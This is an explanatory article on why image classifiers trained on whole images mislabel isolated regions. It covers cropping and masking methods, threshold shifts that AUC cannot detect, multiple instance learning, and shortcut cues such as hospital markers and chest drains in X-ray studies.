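# How classifiers trained on whole images mislabel image regions shown alone

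## What goes wrong when a whole-image classifier sees only a part

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Developers train it on labelled images by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In many applications, every training image is complete and has one label for the whole image. A model trained only this way is a whole-image classifier, and it can mislabel part of an image shown without the rest.

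In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a whole-image classifier for chest X-rays. Given the complete film of a patient with pneumonia in the right lung, the classifier returns a pneumonia probability of 0.91 and the correct label, "pneumonia". A physician then cuts the right lung out of the film, enlarges the cut-out to the size of a full film and runs it through the same classifier. A radiologist would still recognise the infection from the white patch in the cut-out, but the classifier now returns a probability of 0.23 and the label "normal". When the physician repeats this with other patients, the classifier labels almost every cut-out "normal", whether the lung is infected or healthy.

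The cut-out lung is a part, and everything else on the film is its context, including the heart, the other lung, the shoulders and the letters the technician placed in the corner. A part's source label is the label of the film it came from. Its part label is the one an expert would give to the part itself, where that is possible. In the illustration, both labels are "pneumonia". They can also differ, as with the same patient's healthy left lung, which has the source label "pneumonia" but which an expert would label "healthy".

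### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an X-ray film as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The classifier passes this grid through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, to produce perhaps a thousand numbers, called features, that describe the image as a whole. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get the score, *z*. Training has adjusted the weights so that *z* tends to be high for films with pneumonia and low for films without.

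A score can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.3 gives 0.91, and a score of −1.2 gives 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels a film "pneumonia" if its probability is at least 0.5, which means *z* is at least 0, and "normal" otherwise. The people who deploy the classifier choose the threshold, and they will set it lower for a screening programme that should miss very few cases. With more than two classes, the network usually computes one score per class. The softmax function divides e^z for each class by the sum of these values over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

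How accurate the "probability" is depends on the training. The formula does not guarantee that nine out of ten films with an output of 0.9 show pneumonia, and even if that holds for whole films, it may not hold for cut-outs. Unless the developers added a class for unreadable images or a rule for withholding an answer, the procedure also labels every crop "pneumonia" or "normal", even one of plain background.

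Classifiers differ in how they combine information from distant regions. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each number in its first layer depends only on a small area. Further layers widen this area. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains that after three layers of 3×3 filters, one number depends on an area of 7×7 pixels. Deep layers draw on much larger areas, and the network commonly averages over all positions before it computes the score.

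*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that includes a code for the patch's position. In self-attention, every token takes in information from all the others, and one extra token collects the information that the last layer uses to compute the scores. Distant regions can therefore interact from the first layer on, whereas the early layers of a CNN combine only nearby pixels. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) examined this contrast.

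Both designs score the image as a whole, and neither contains a separate score for the right lung. Removing the context changes the features from which the last layer computes *z*. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues expected context to play a natural role wherever a model processes whole images in both training and testing. The physician in the illustration keeps the model but tests it on only part of an image.

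### Ways of isolating a part

The physician's method of cropping and resizing is simple, but it can change a region's shape, size and position as well as remove its surroundings. Suppose the lung measures 200 by 400 pixels and the classifier expects 512 by 512. Resizing then stretches the lung by a factor of 2.56 in width and 1.28 in height, and a round shadow 20 pixels across becomes an oval of about 51 by 26. Padding the crop with black borders can preserve the proportions, but the magnification still changes and the borders are new content. Cropping also discards the region's position in the frame, so a patch from the top of the lung may end up in the middle of the image.

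Masking leaves the part where it was, at its original size, and overwrites the other pixels with a fill. A CNN needs a fill because its filters require a number at every position. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred version of the region among the common choices, and find no clear justification for treating any of these as a good stand-in for absence. A more elaborate option is to have a second model generate tissue for the gap. The mask's outline can follow the exact border of the lung or a rectangle around it. The exact border preserves the lung's shape even if everything inside is black, while the rectangle may include part of the heart.

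A third method works with vision transformers, which take in an image as a set of tokens, one per patch. One can drop the tokens for the unwanted patches and run the network on the rest, with no need to fill the removed area. A 512 by 512 pixel image split into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 1,024 tokens, and a lung that covers a quarter of the film leaves 256 of them. These keep their position codes, so the network still receives information about where in the film they came from. However, the cut can only follow patch edges, and a model trained only on sets of 1,024 tokens now has to work with far fewer.

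All of these methods serve occlusion tests, in which researchers hide or isolate regions and watch the output. A hide-one test covers one region and keeps the rest, while a show-only test, like the physician's experiment, keeps one region and covers the rest. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) turned the same contrast into two optimisation problems. The "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the score up. Hiding a region may have little effect even if that region alone is enough to keep the score high. This can happen when both lungs show the disease, because the classifier can still use the other lung.

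Occlusion tests also differ in which model receives the altered images. A fixed-model test uses the model already trained on whole images. In a retrained-model test, researchers alter the training and test images in the same way and train a new model on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, named one such procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It checks whether the pixels that an explanation method ranks as important carry the information. Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test images, but it also replaces the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result then reflects the dataset more than any particular model.

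Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) included all four combinations in a single study, *Mask of truth*. They masked chest X-rays to remove the lungs or to keep only the lungs, using both exact outlines and rectangles. They then trained one set of models on full films and a separate set on each masked version. Testing the full-film models on masked films is a fixed-model test, and testing each of the other models on films with its own type of mask is a retrained-model test.

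### Directional bias and how to measure it

A classifier usually makes more mistakes when it sees less of an image. Directional bias is a more specific problem, in which the predictions tilt systematically towards one class. For example, two classifiers might each label 200 crops, of which 100 show pneumonia and 100 do not, according to their part labels. The first gets 60 right in each group. The second gets only 20 of the pneumonia crops right, but all 100 of the normal ones. Both have an accuracy of 60 per cent, but the first classifier's errors are split evenly between the two groups, while all 80 of the second's are missed cases of pneumonia.

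Measuring accuracy separately for each class shows the difference between the two classifiers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. The first classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 60 per cent each, while the second has a sensitivity of 20 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent. Overall accuracy is especially misleading if one class is rare. In a set with 900 normal crops and 100 crops with pneumonia, a classifier that always returns "normal" is right in 90 per cent of cases.

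Favouring one class can be correct. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia and a crop contains nothing informative, the best available estimate of the probability of pneumonia is 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the label must be "normal". The bias is a problem when, as in the physician's case, the crop contains enough evidence for the right label and the classifier still errs towards one class.

Medical imaging studies often report a different measure, the AUC. The letters stand for "area under the curve"; the curve in question plots sensitivity against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. An equivalent definition is easier to use. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half:

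AUC = P(z₊ > z₋) + ½ P(z₊ = z₋)

A value of 1 means that every diseased film scores above every healthy one, and a value of 0.5 is what uninformative scores would give. Sourget and colleagues chose this measure because it does not depend on a threshold, which also makes it suitable for comparing models. For the same reason, it cannot detect one form of directional bias. Suppose that cropping lowers the score of every film by 3.5 points. The following table shows the effect on six invented films, with the physician's first patient as film B. A film that scores at least 0 is labeled "pneumonia".

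| Film | True condition | Score, whole film | Label, whole film | Score, crop | Label, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | 3.0 | pneumonia | −0.5 | normal |
| B | pneumonia | 2.3 | pneumonia | −1.2 | normal |
| C | pneumonia | 0.8 | pneumonia | −2.7 | normal |
| D | normal | 1.2 | pneumonia | −2.3 | normal |
| E | normal | −0.9 | normal | −4.4 | normal |
| F | normal | −2.1 | normal | −5.6 | normal |

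Three diseased and three healthy films form nine pairs. When the classifier scores the whole films, the diseased film scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. When it scores the crops, the same eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is again 0.89. But sensitivity falls from three out of three to zero, and specificity rises from two out of three to three out of three, because the classifier no longer labels any film "pneumonia", including healthy film D. If cropping had instead raised every score by 3.5 points, the classifier would have labeled all six crops "pneumonia", and the AUC would have been the same.

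The reason is elementary. If *c* is the amount added, z₊ + c is greater than z₋ + c exactly when z₊ is greater than z₋, so no pair changes its order. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, state the general rule: the curve, and hence the area under it, stays identical under any transformation that preserves the strict order of the scores. (The shift here runs across images. Adding the same amount to the scores of all classes for a single image does nothing at all, since the softmax function depends only on the differences between them.)

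An unchanged AUC means that the crops' scores separate sick from healthy lungs as well as before, and that the errors come from the threshold's position. Moving the threshold on *z* from 0 to −3.5 would restore all six original labels, but someone has to know that the scores have shifted and by how much. In practice, the threshold is set before the new images arrive. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes the clinical version of this problem, in which a new scanner may leave a model's ability to discriminate intact but move its outputs across a preset threshold, leading to underdiagnosis or overdiagnosis.

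A perfectly uniform shift is an idealisation. If cropping lowers the scores of diseased films more than those of healthy ones, pairs can change order and the AUC may fall. A uniform shift also affects the AUC if the test set mixes whole films with crops, because it then changes only some of the scores. For all twelve scores in the table, the AUC is 28/36, or about 0.78. If the test set contains only crops, one needs both the AUC and the per-class accuracy at the original threshold.

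### Five possible causes

Several things, alone or together, could have pushed the physician's crops towards "normal". The target label may be ill-defined, because the training labels applied to whole films and nobody settled which label a lone lung should get. The context may have predicted the label in the training data, so that a score which depended on it drops without it. The features inside the part may be interpretable only alongside other regions, as the width of a heart is hard to interpret without the width of the chest. The classifier may have a default class, which it outputs whenever evidence for the alternative is missing for any reason. The mask or the crop may itself act as a signal, if a black border or an unusual magnification resembles something that went with one class during training.

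## What counts as the right label for a part

Whether a classifier mislabels a part depends on which label counts as right. If it outputs "normal" for the healthy left lung of the physician's first patient, that output is wrong according to the source label but right according to the part label.

There is also a third standard, which is the best estimate of the source label that anyone could make from the part alone. It is a probability:

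P(positive | part) = Σ P(positive | whole) × P(whole | part)

The sum covers every whole image that contains this part. It averages the probabilities that these images are positive, giving more weight to images that are more likely to be the source of the part.

### One lesion in sixteen tiles

Suppose a collection has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative images, each cut into 16 tiles. Every positive image has a lesion in exactly one tile, and lesion-free tiles look the same in positive and negative images. The three targets are as follows.

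| Tile | Number of tiles | Part label | Source label | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, from a positive image | 1,000 | positive | positive | 1 |
| No lesion, from a positive image | 15,000 | negative | positive | 0.48 |
| No lesion, from a negative image | 16,000 | negative | negative | 0.48 |

The value 0.48 is the fraction of lesion-free tiles that come from positive images (15,000 of 31,000).

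A classifier that detected every lesion and never raised a false alarm would be perfect when measured against the part labels, but it would get only 17,000 of the 32,000 tiles (53 per cent) right when measured against the source labels. Its sensitivity would be about 6 per cent and its specificity 100 per cent. This would look like an extreme directional bias towards "negative", although the classifier had made no mistakes about what the tiles contain. No other method could beat 53 per cent, because the lesion-free tiles do not contain the information needed to distinguish their sources.

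The best estimate also depends on how common positive images are. A lesion-free tile lowers the odds of a positive image by only 1/16. If 52 per cent of the images were positive instead of 50, the best estimate for a lesion-free tile would be just above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the best guess for every tile in the collection would then be "positive", even though the part labels would not have changed.

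A whole-image classifier has not learned to match any of these targets on parts, because its training rewards good estimates for whole images and does not directly constrain its output for a lone tile. In a retrained-model test, the model is trained on tiles with source labels, so it does learn to approximate the best estimate. Anyone who claims that a classifier mislabels parts therefore has to say which target they mean. The physician's complaint about the infected lungs holds under all three targets, since a clearly visible infection also puts the best estimate close to 1. Labeling the healthy lungs of pneumonia patients "normal" is an error only against the source label.

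### Tiles with the label of their centre cell

Even when every small tile in a dataset has its own label, it can be unclear what the label describes. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) examines such a case, using 2,116 tiles of breast tissue, each 200 by 200 pixels. Each tile was labelled cancer or healthy based only on the cell at its centre, even when other cells were visible. The researchers trained a network on these tiles without the random shifts that developers often apply to training images, to amplify the effect of this labelling.

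Heatmaps of each pixel's contribution to the output showed that the network relied mostly on the centre of the tile. It performed well on test tiles that followed the same labelling rule, but on other tiles it sometimes missed cancer, mainly when the cancer cells were not at the centre. For comparison, Hägele and colleagues trained a second network on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels. Crops of this size always include the middle of the original tile, so the cell that determined the label stayed visible but appeared in different places. In the second network, the contributions were spread more evenly across the image, and the team report a trend towards a 5 per cent better AUC.

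The first network had learned a reasonable way to judge whether the centre cell is cancerous, but a pathologist who runs it across a slide wants to know whether there is cancer anywhere in the tile. Moving a tumour from the centre to the edge changes the correct label for the first task but not for the second. A test set labelled by the centre cell cannot reveal this difference.

### Parts with no label of their own

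For some conditions, no expert could supply a part label. Radiologists usually call an adult's heart enlarged if it takes up more than about half the width of the chest on a standard frontal X-ray. A crop of the heart alone has no part label for this condition because it doesn't show the width of the chest. Eye doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the size of the cup, a pale hollow, relative to the optic disc around it. An expert can measure this ratio in a crop of the whole disc but not in a crop of the cup alone. Parts without a part label still have a source label. They also have a best estimate, because a very wide heart, for example, is more likely to come from an X-ray labeled "enlarged".

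In everyday photographs too, the right label for a part can be unclear. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a zebra, whose stripes can look much like patches from a white tiger, a purse or a marble cake. A striped patch may make "zebra" more likely, but it is hard to say whether the patch itself is a zebra. The paper also repeats an older example in which a photograph counts as a beach only if it contains both sand and water, so a patch showing only one of them cannot be labelled "beach".

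Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) point out in *xMIL* that a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look too similar to distinguish in a small patch. The tissue is still either malignant or not, and a pathologist who sees the whole slide may be able to tell. The patch's label then depends on whether the expert saw the patch alone or in its place on the slide, so a study that uses expert labels should state which.

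### One label for a bag of patches

Multiple instance learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with this mismatch between labels for wholes and labels for parts. It treats each training example as a bag of instances and gives the learner one label per bag. In pathology, the bag is usually a digitised slide and the instances are small patches cut from it. *Introducing instance label correlation in multiple instance learning* (Morales-Álvarez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) explains that labelling every patch would take pathologists far too long, whereas one label per slide is manageable. A model trained this way is a whole-image classifier, though many such models can also score a single patch.

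The standard assumption is that every patch has a hidden label *y*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and that the bag is positive if at least one patch is:

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

The sixteen tiles satisfy this rule, but the beach does not. *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022) notes that the rule may also fail if slides can belong to several classes or have several labels. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) applies the same idea to a classifier's outputs and assumes that the whole gets a positive label if some subset of its parts would get one alone. A classifier that satisfies this assumption can never label a part positive and the whole negative. It can label the whole positive and a part negative, as the physician's classifier does, because the assumption does not require any particular part to be positive alone.

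Even if the standard assumption holds, good accuracy on bags does not ensure good accuracy on patches. If a slide has 50 cancerous patches and the model detects only one, the slide's label is still correct, and training does not penalize the other 49 misses. In negative bags, however, a single false alarm makes the bag's label wrong. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a model that mislabels only 1 per cent of the patches in each negative bag but gets every one of those bags wrong. Training on bag labels therefore penalizes false alarms on healthy slides more reliably than missed patches on diseased ones, which can bias the model towards "healthy".

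*Not-so-supervised* (Cheplygina, de Bruijne and Pluim, 2018), a medical imaging survey, cites a comparison of methods on slides of Barrett's cancer, a cancer of the oesophagus. Labels were available for both whole slides and patches. The method that did best on whole slides was of a type that does not label patches at all. The method that did best on patches did reasonably well on slides, but other methods did better.

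Carbonneau and colleagues compared methods on 58 problems drawn from photographs, recordings of birdsong and newsgroup posts, all with known labels for the parts. The two methods that labelled parts best both first gave each part the label of its bag, then trained an ordinary classifier on the parts. The tile example suggests why such a crude approach can work. Training on source labels pushes the scores towards 1 for lesion tiles and 0.48 for the rest, so a threshold between these values recovers every part label, even though 15,000 of the training labels were wrong as part labels. The 58 problems were small by current standards, and the comparison did not include the deep networks that pathologists now use.

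### Unit tests for multiple instance models

In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) designed checks for multiple instance models similar to software unit tests, which are small checks that a piece of code does what it should. Each item in their bags is a list of 16 random numbers instead of an image patch. Every bag has background items, and a positive bag also has one to four items of a kind that makes it positive. During training, every negative bag and no positive bag also contains a "poison" item, which is easy to recognise because its values are all close to −10.

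A model can separate the training bags perfectly either by detecting the positive items, as the standard assumption requires, or by calling every bag positive unless it contains the poison. In the test set, the poison is in the positive bags instead of the negative ones. Detecting the positive items still works there, but a model that relies on the poison gets every bag wrong.

Raff and Holt trained each deep model on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. Four popular designs, MI-Net, MIL-Pooling, TransMIL and GNN-MIL, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test, where every positive bag scored below every negative one. A fifth, based on a Hopfield network, barely learned the training set, so little can be concluded from its test AUC of 0.488. The two models that passed, each with an AUC of 1.000, were CausalMIL and mi-Net, an older design that scores each item separately and takes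 the highest score.

A model that labels everything positive unless it detects the poison would also label a background item shown alone "positive", although the item has no positive feature. The study did not test this, but it follows from the rule. The study also doesn't show how often models learn such a rule from real slides, because its poison was a perfect predictor and deliberately easier to learn than the true signal.

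Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model is sound. One older method ignores the bag structure by design and still reached a test AUC of 0.998. In two further tests, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of item. The first again used poison, and MIL-Pooling scored 1.000 while TransMIL scored 0.000. The second was meant to catch models that merely count, so its negative test bags contained 35 to 40 copies of one kind of item instead of the one or two seen in training. On that test, TransMIL scored 1.000, MIL-Pooling 0.477 and GNN-MIL 0.000.

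### Evidence that depends on the rest of the slide

Hense and colleagues propose replacing patch labels with evidence scores, which may depend on the other patches in the bag. A patch's score is positive if the patch supports the bag's label, negative if it counts against it, and zero if it is irrelevant. In one of their test tasks, a bag of handwritten digits is positive if it contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4. A 2 counts as evidence if the bag also contains a 1 or a 3, so it has no fixed label.

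They compared several ways of estimating these scores. The simplest, a show-only test, gives the model each patch as a bag of one. Their own method, xMIL-LRP, runs the model on the complete bag, then traces the output back through the network to divide it among the patches. On the digit task with consecutive numbers, using TransMIL, the show-only scores reached 0.77, where 1 is perfect and random scores get 0.54. xMIL-LRP reached 0.81, so keeping the context helped modestly.

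On real slides, which average about 10,000 patches each, the difference was sometimes much larger. No true evidence scores exist for these slides, so the team removed patches in order of their estimated scores, highest first, and tracked how quickly the model's output fell. The table gives the average area under the resulting curve for TransMIL. A low value means the model's output depended on the patches with the highest scores.

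| Task | Random order | Each patch alone | xMIL-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases in lymph nodes | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Subtype of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection in head and neck tumours | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 gene mutation in lung cancer | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The show-only scores were fairly informative for metastasis, which is often visible in a single patch, but hardly better than a random order for HPV (human papillomavirus). The model's design also matters. With a simpler model that takes a weighted average of the patches, the show-only scores for the TP53 task were almost as good as xMIL-LRP's (0.34 versus 0.31). TransMIL lets patches influence one another before it combines them, which probably explains why a lone patch is a poorer guide to its behaviour. All these figures describe what the models use, not whether a given patch contains infected or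 mutated tissue.

TransMIL gave one head and neck slide an HPV score close to 0, but it scored every patch from that slide, shown alone, between 0.95 and 0.97. (The paper calls the slide both a false negative and a false positive, but the gap is the same either way.) Hense and colleagues saw this pattern on various slides. With a threshold of 0.5, the pattern breaks the rule that a positive part makes the whole positive. The patch scores are also implausible as best estimates. Only 43 of the 433 slides in the dataset came from infected tumours, so a patch with no information about infection should score about 0.1. The cause is not established, but a model that predicts "positive" unless there is evidence against it, like those that failed the unit test, would behave this way.

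It is difficult to check any of this against part labels because few datasets have them. Cheplygina and colleagues found that studies often did not evaluate the labelling of regions for this reason. Eight years later, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have still barely investigated the validity of heatmaps for multiple instance models in pathology, and proposes a framework for doing so. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a valid heatmap does not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. Its method measures how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable rules. Such a rule can describe a combination of tissue features, which may have a clear meaning even if none of the patches has its own label.

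## Surroundings that predict the label

If the letters in the corner of the physician's film identify a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients, they predict the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A classifier can then lower its training error by using them. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes a real case in which CNNs could identify almost perfectly which hospital a chest X-ray came from. Pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, and this information influenced the pneumonia predictions.

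A shortcut in the context can cause two errors. In a simple model, the score of the physician's first film is the sum of a constant and separate contributions from the infected lung and the letters.

| Input | Lung | Letters | Constant | Score | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film | 1.3 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2.3 | 0.91 | pneumonia |
| Lung alone | 1.3 | none | −2.5 | −1.2 | 0.23 | normal |
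| Letters alone | none | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | pneumonia |

The classifier no longer labels the lung "pneumonia" when the letters are removed, although the infection is as visible as before. It also gives that label to the letters alone. Deep networks combine regions in more complicated ways, but they can make both errors too.

Removing a cue biases the classifier against the class the cue supported. If the letters had come from a clinic for routine check-ups and lowered the score, cropping them out would have pushed the scores towards "pneumonia". Cropping can also lower the AUC because it shifts scores unevenly. Healthy films mostly lack the letters, so their scores hardly change, while the diseased films lose 3.5 points each.

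### Two early demonstrations

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the first error in everyday photographs in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. In COCO-Stuff, the image collection they used, skateboards usually appear with people. They chose 20 such pairs and tested how well a standard network recognised the first item of each pair with and without the second. They measured this by mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks images that contain the object above those that don't, up to a maximum of 100. The network scored 66.2 when the second item was present and 24.5 when it was absent.

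Kim, Zhang and colleagues repeated the study in 2021. They rewrote the software because the original code was not public, and found a similar gap, though not identical numbers. Both teams used complete photographs, so cropping or masking cannot explain the gap. Part of it may come from the measure, because average precision also falls when the target images are rarer, and photographs of skateboards without people are rarer than those with people.

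*Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines the second error. Its main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The researchers removed pixels step by step, keeping those that best preserved the network's confidence. With 95 per cent of the pixels gone and about 51 left, the networks still predicted the class with high confidence, although people could not make out anything meaningful.

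New networks trained on only these pixels did almost as well as networks trained on whole images, so the pixels carried patterns that predict the labels in this dataset. Some of the pixels may have belonged to the object rather than the background. The search selected the pixels that worked best for the network, so the result doesn't mean that any 51 pixels would work. Both studies used convolutional networks that are now several years old, and neither shows how often current models make these errors.

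### Chest X-rays without lungs

The chest X-ray experiments by Sourget and colleagues, published in 2025, are closer to the physician's case. The team used 93,203 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and kept a fifth for testing. They made four masked versions of the films by either removing the lungs or keeping only the lungs, each with an exact outline or a rectangle. They trained a separate DenseNet-121, a widely used CNN, on the full films and on each masked version, then tested every model on all five versions.

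The films carried labels for five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion) and air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax). For all five, the models trained on full films did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs, cut out along their exact outline, remained. On these cut-outs, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to 0.5 or below it. An earlier version of the paper gives the figures for effusion:

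| Test images | AUC for effusion, models trained on full films |
|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, exact outline | 0.47 |
| Only the lungs, rectangle | 0.91 |

An AUC of 0.47 is about chance, so changing the threshold cannot make the labels reliable. Sourget and colleagues did not report sensitivity and specificity, so their experiment shows a severe loss of discrimination but does not show that the classifier favours "normal".

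Whichever mask was used, the retrained models did well on images masked the same way as their training images, with AUCs for effusion between 0.85 and 0.93. Even the models given only the area outside the rectangle, with both lungs and most of the heart hidden, reached at least 0.74 for every condition, with pneumonia the lowest. Simple models given tabular data instead of images reached only 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The outer parts of a PadChest film therefore contain a good deal of information about the label.

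A radiology resident with five years of experience could use almost none of the information outside the lungs. He examined 75 test films, three for each combination of condition and image version. In the films with the lungs removed, he found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible if the mask follows the lungs exactly.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologist, because the networks had trained on thousands of masked films and he had practised on ten images. He was also only one reader, and he found some of the complete films difficult too. His result is good evidence that the masked films contain few signs of disease that a radiologist would recognise, but they may still contain signs that radiologists do not normally look for.

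### Why the cut-out lungs failed

Sourget and colleagues say the combined results support their suspicion that PadChest contains shortcuts. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each region contributes to the output, and found that pacemakers raised the score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). People with cardiomegaly often have other heart problems, but a pacemaker is not itself a sign of it. On films without lungs, SHAP also highlighted areas at the edge of the image that had no apparent medical relevance.

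Some of the context, however, contains real signs of disease. The heart lies between the lungs, so the exact lung mask removes the organ a classifier needs to detect cardiomegaly. Fluid in a pleural effusion collects around the lung and, depending on the mask, can fall outside the outline. For these two conditions, a model that does better without the lungs than with only the lungs may be using these real signs.

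The mask itself could also have hurt performance. A model trained on full films was not trained on lung shapes against a black background, and black pixels along the border change the features computed from the tissue next to it. The team compared the features of masked and complete films using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. Films with the lungs removed scored 0.90 and lungs in a rectangle 0.89, but exact lung cut-outs scored only 0.76. This fits the AUCs for effusion, although the researchers warn against relying too much on such comparisons.

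The rectangle helps to separate these explanations. Like the exact outline, it removes the corners and edges of the film, but the AUC for effusion was 0.91 with the rectangle and 0.47 with the exact outline. Losing shortcuts in the outer film therefore cannot explain the drop to 0.47. The cause must lie in what the rectangle preserves and the exact outline doesn't, which includes the heart, the pleural space, any devices between the lungs and a more natural border around the lung tissue. When the researchers gradually enlarged the exact mask to include more of the surroundings, the full-film models recovered most of their performance.

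Models trained on the cut-outs did well on them, so missing information inside the lungs is unlikely to explain the failure. Models trained without the rectangle also did well, so the outer film must contain cues that predict the label. Because pneumonia is an infection of the lung itself, those cues are most plausibly shortcuts. But the experiment cannot show how much a full-film model relies on them when given the whole film, because a model can learn a cue when nothing else is available and ignore it otherwise.

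If the cues are specific to PadChest, models that depend on them should do badly on films from elsewhere. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 22,004 complete films from ChestX-ray14, an American dataset. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full films | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Lungs removed, exact outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
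| Lungs removed, rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs, rectangle | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Only lungs, exact outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The models trained without lungs did little better than chance, as the shortcut explanation predicts. However, so did most of the models trained on exact lung cut-outs, which excluded the rest of the film. All four masked versions were at a disadvantage because they had trained on masked films and were now tested on complete ones. The full-film models were trained and tested on complete films, but they also did much worse than on PadChest. Differences between the hospitals' patients, equipment and labels could explain that drop without any shortcut.

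### Chest drains

Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a classifier can detect the drain instead of the trapped air. Such a classifier may miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need an automatic warning.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a 2020 finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues for a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The classifier misses more cases when there is no drain, and this can be observed without masking any part of the images.

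The reverse error occurs when the disease is removed but the drain remains. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays while leaving the drains in place. A classifier still labelled the edited X-rays "pneumothorax" because it was detecting the drains. If the generator has removed every trace of the disease, this kind of edit is more informative than covering the disease with a black rectangle, because the result still looks like an X-ray.

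Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a newer type of model trained on X-rays and medical text. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its features. On ChestX-ray14, the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without, a gap of only 0.028.

The model may still rely on drains despite this small gap. The team's breakdown of the test set suggests that each figure compares diseased and healthy films within one group, where either every film has a drain or none does. If so, a classifier that only detected drains would get an AUC of 0.5 in both groups, with no gap. A more direct test would compare films of untreated pneumothorax with healthy films that contain a drain. In many of these pairs, a classifier that relies on drains would rate the healthy film as more likely to show pneumothorax.

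The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled the diseased films, but another network had labelled the healthy ones, and it marked 10,494 of the 22,931 healthy test films as having a drain. The researchers checked five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors like these would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect. The model's confidence in the later layers varied with drain status, which the researchers consider consistent with a shortcut.

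### Images with the object removed

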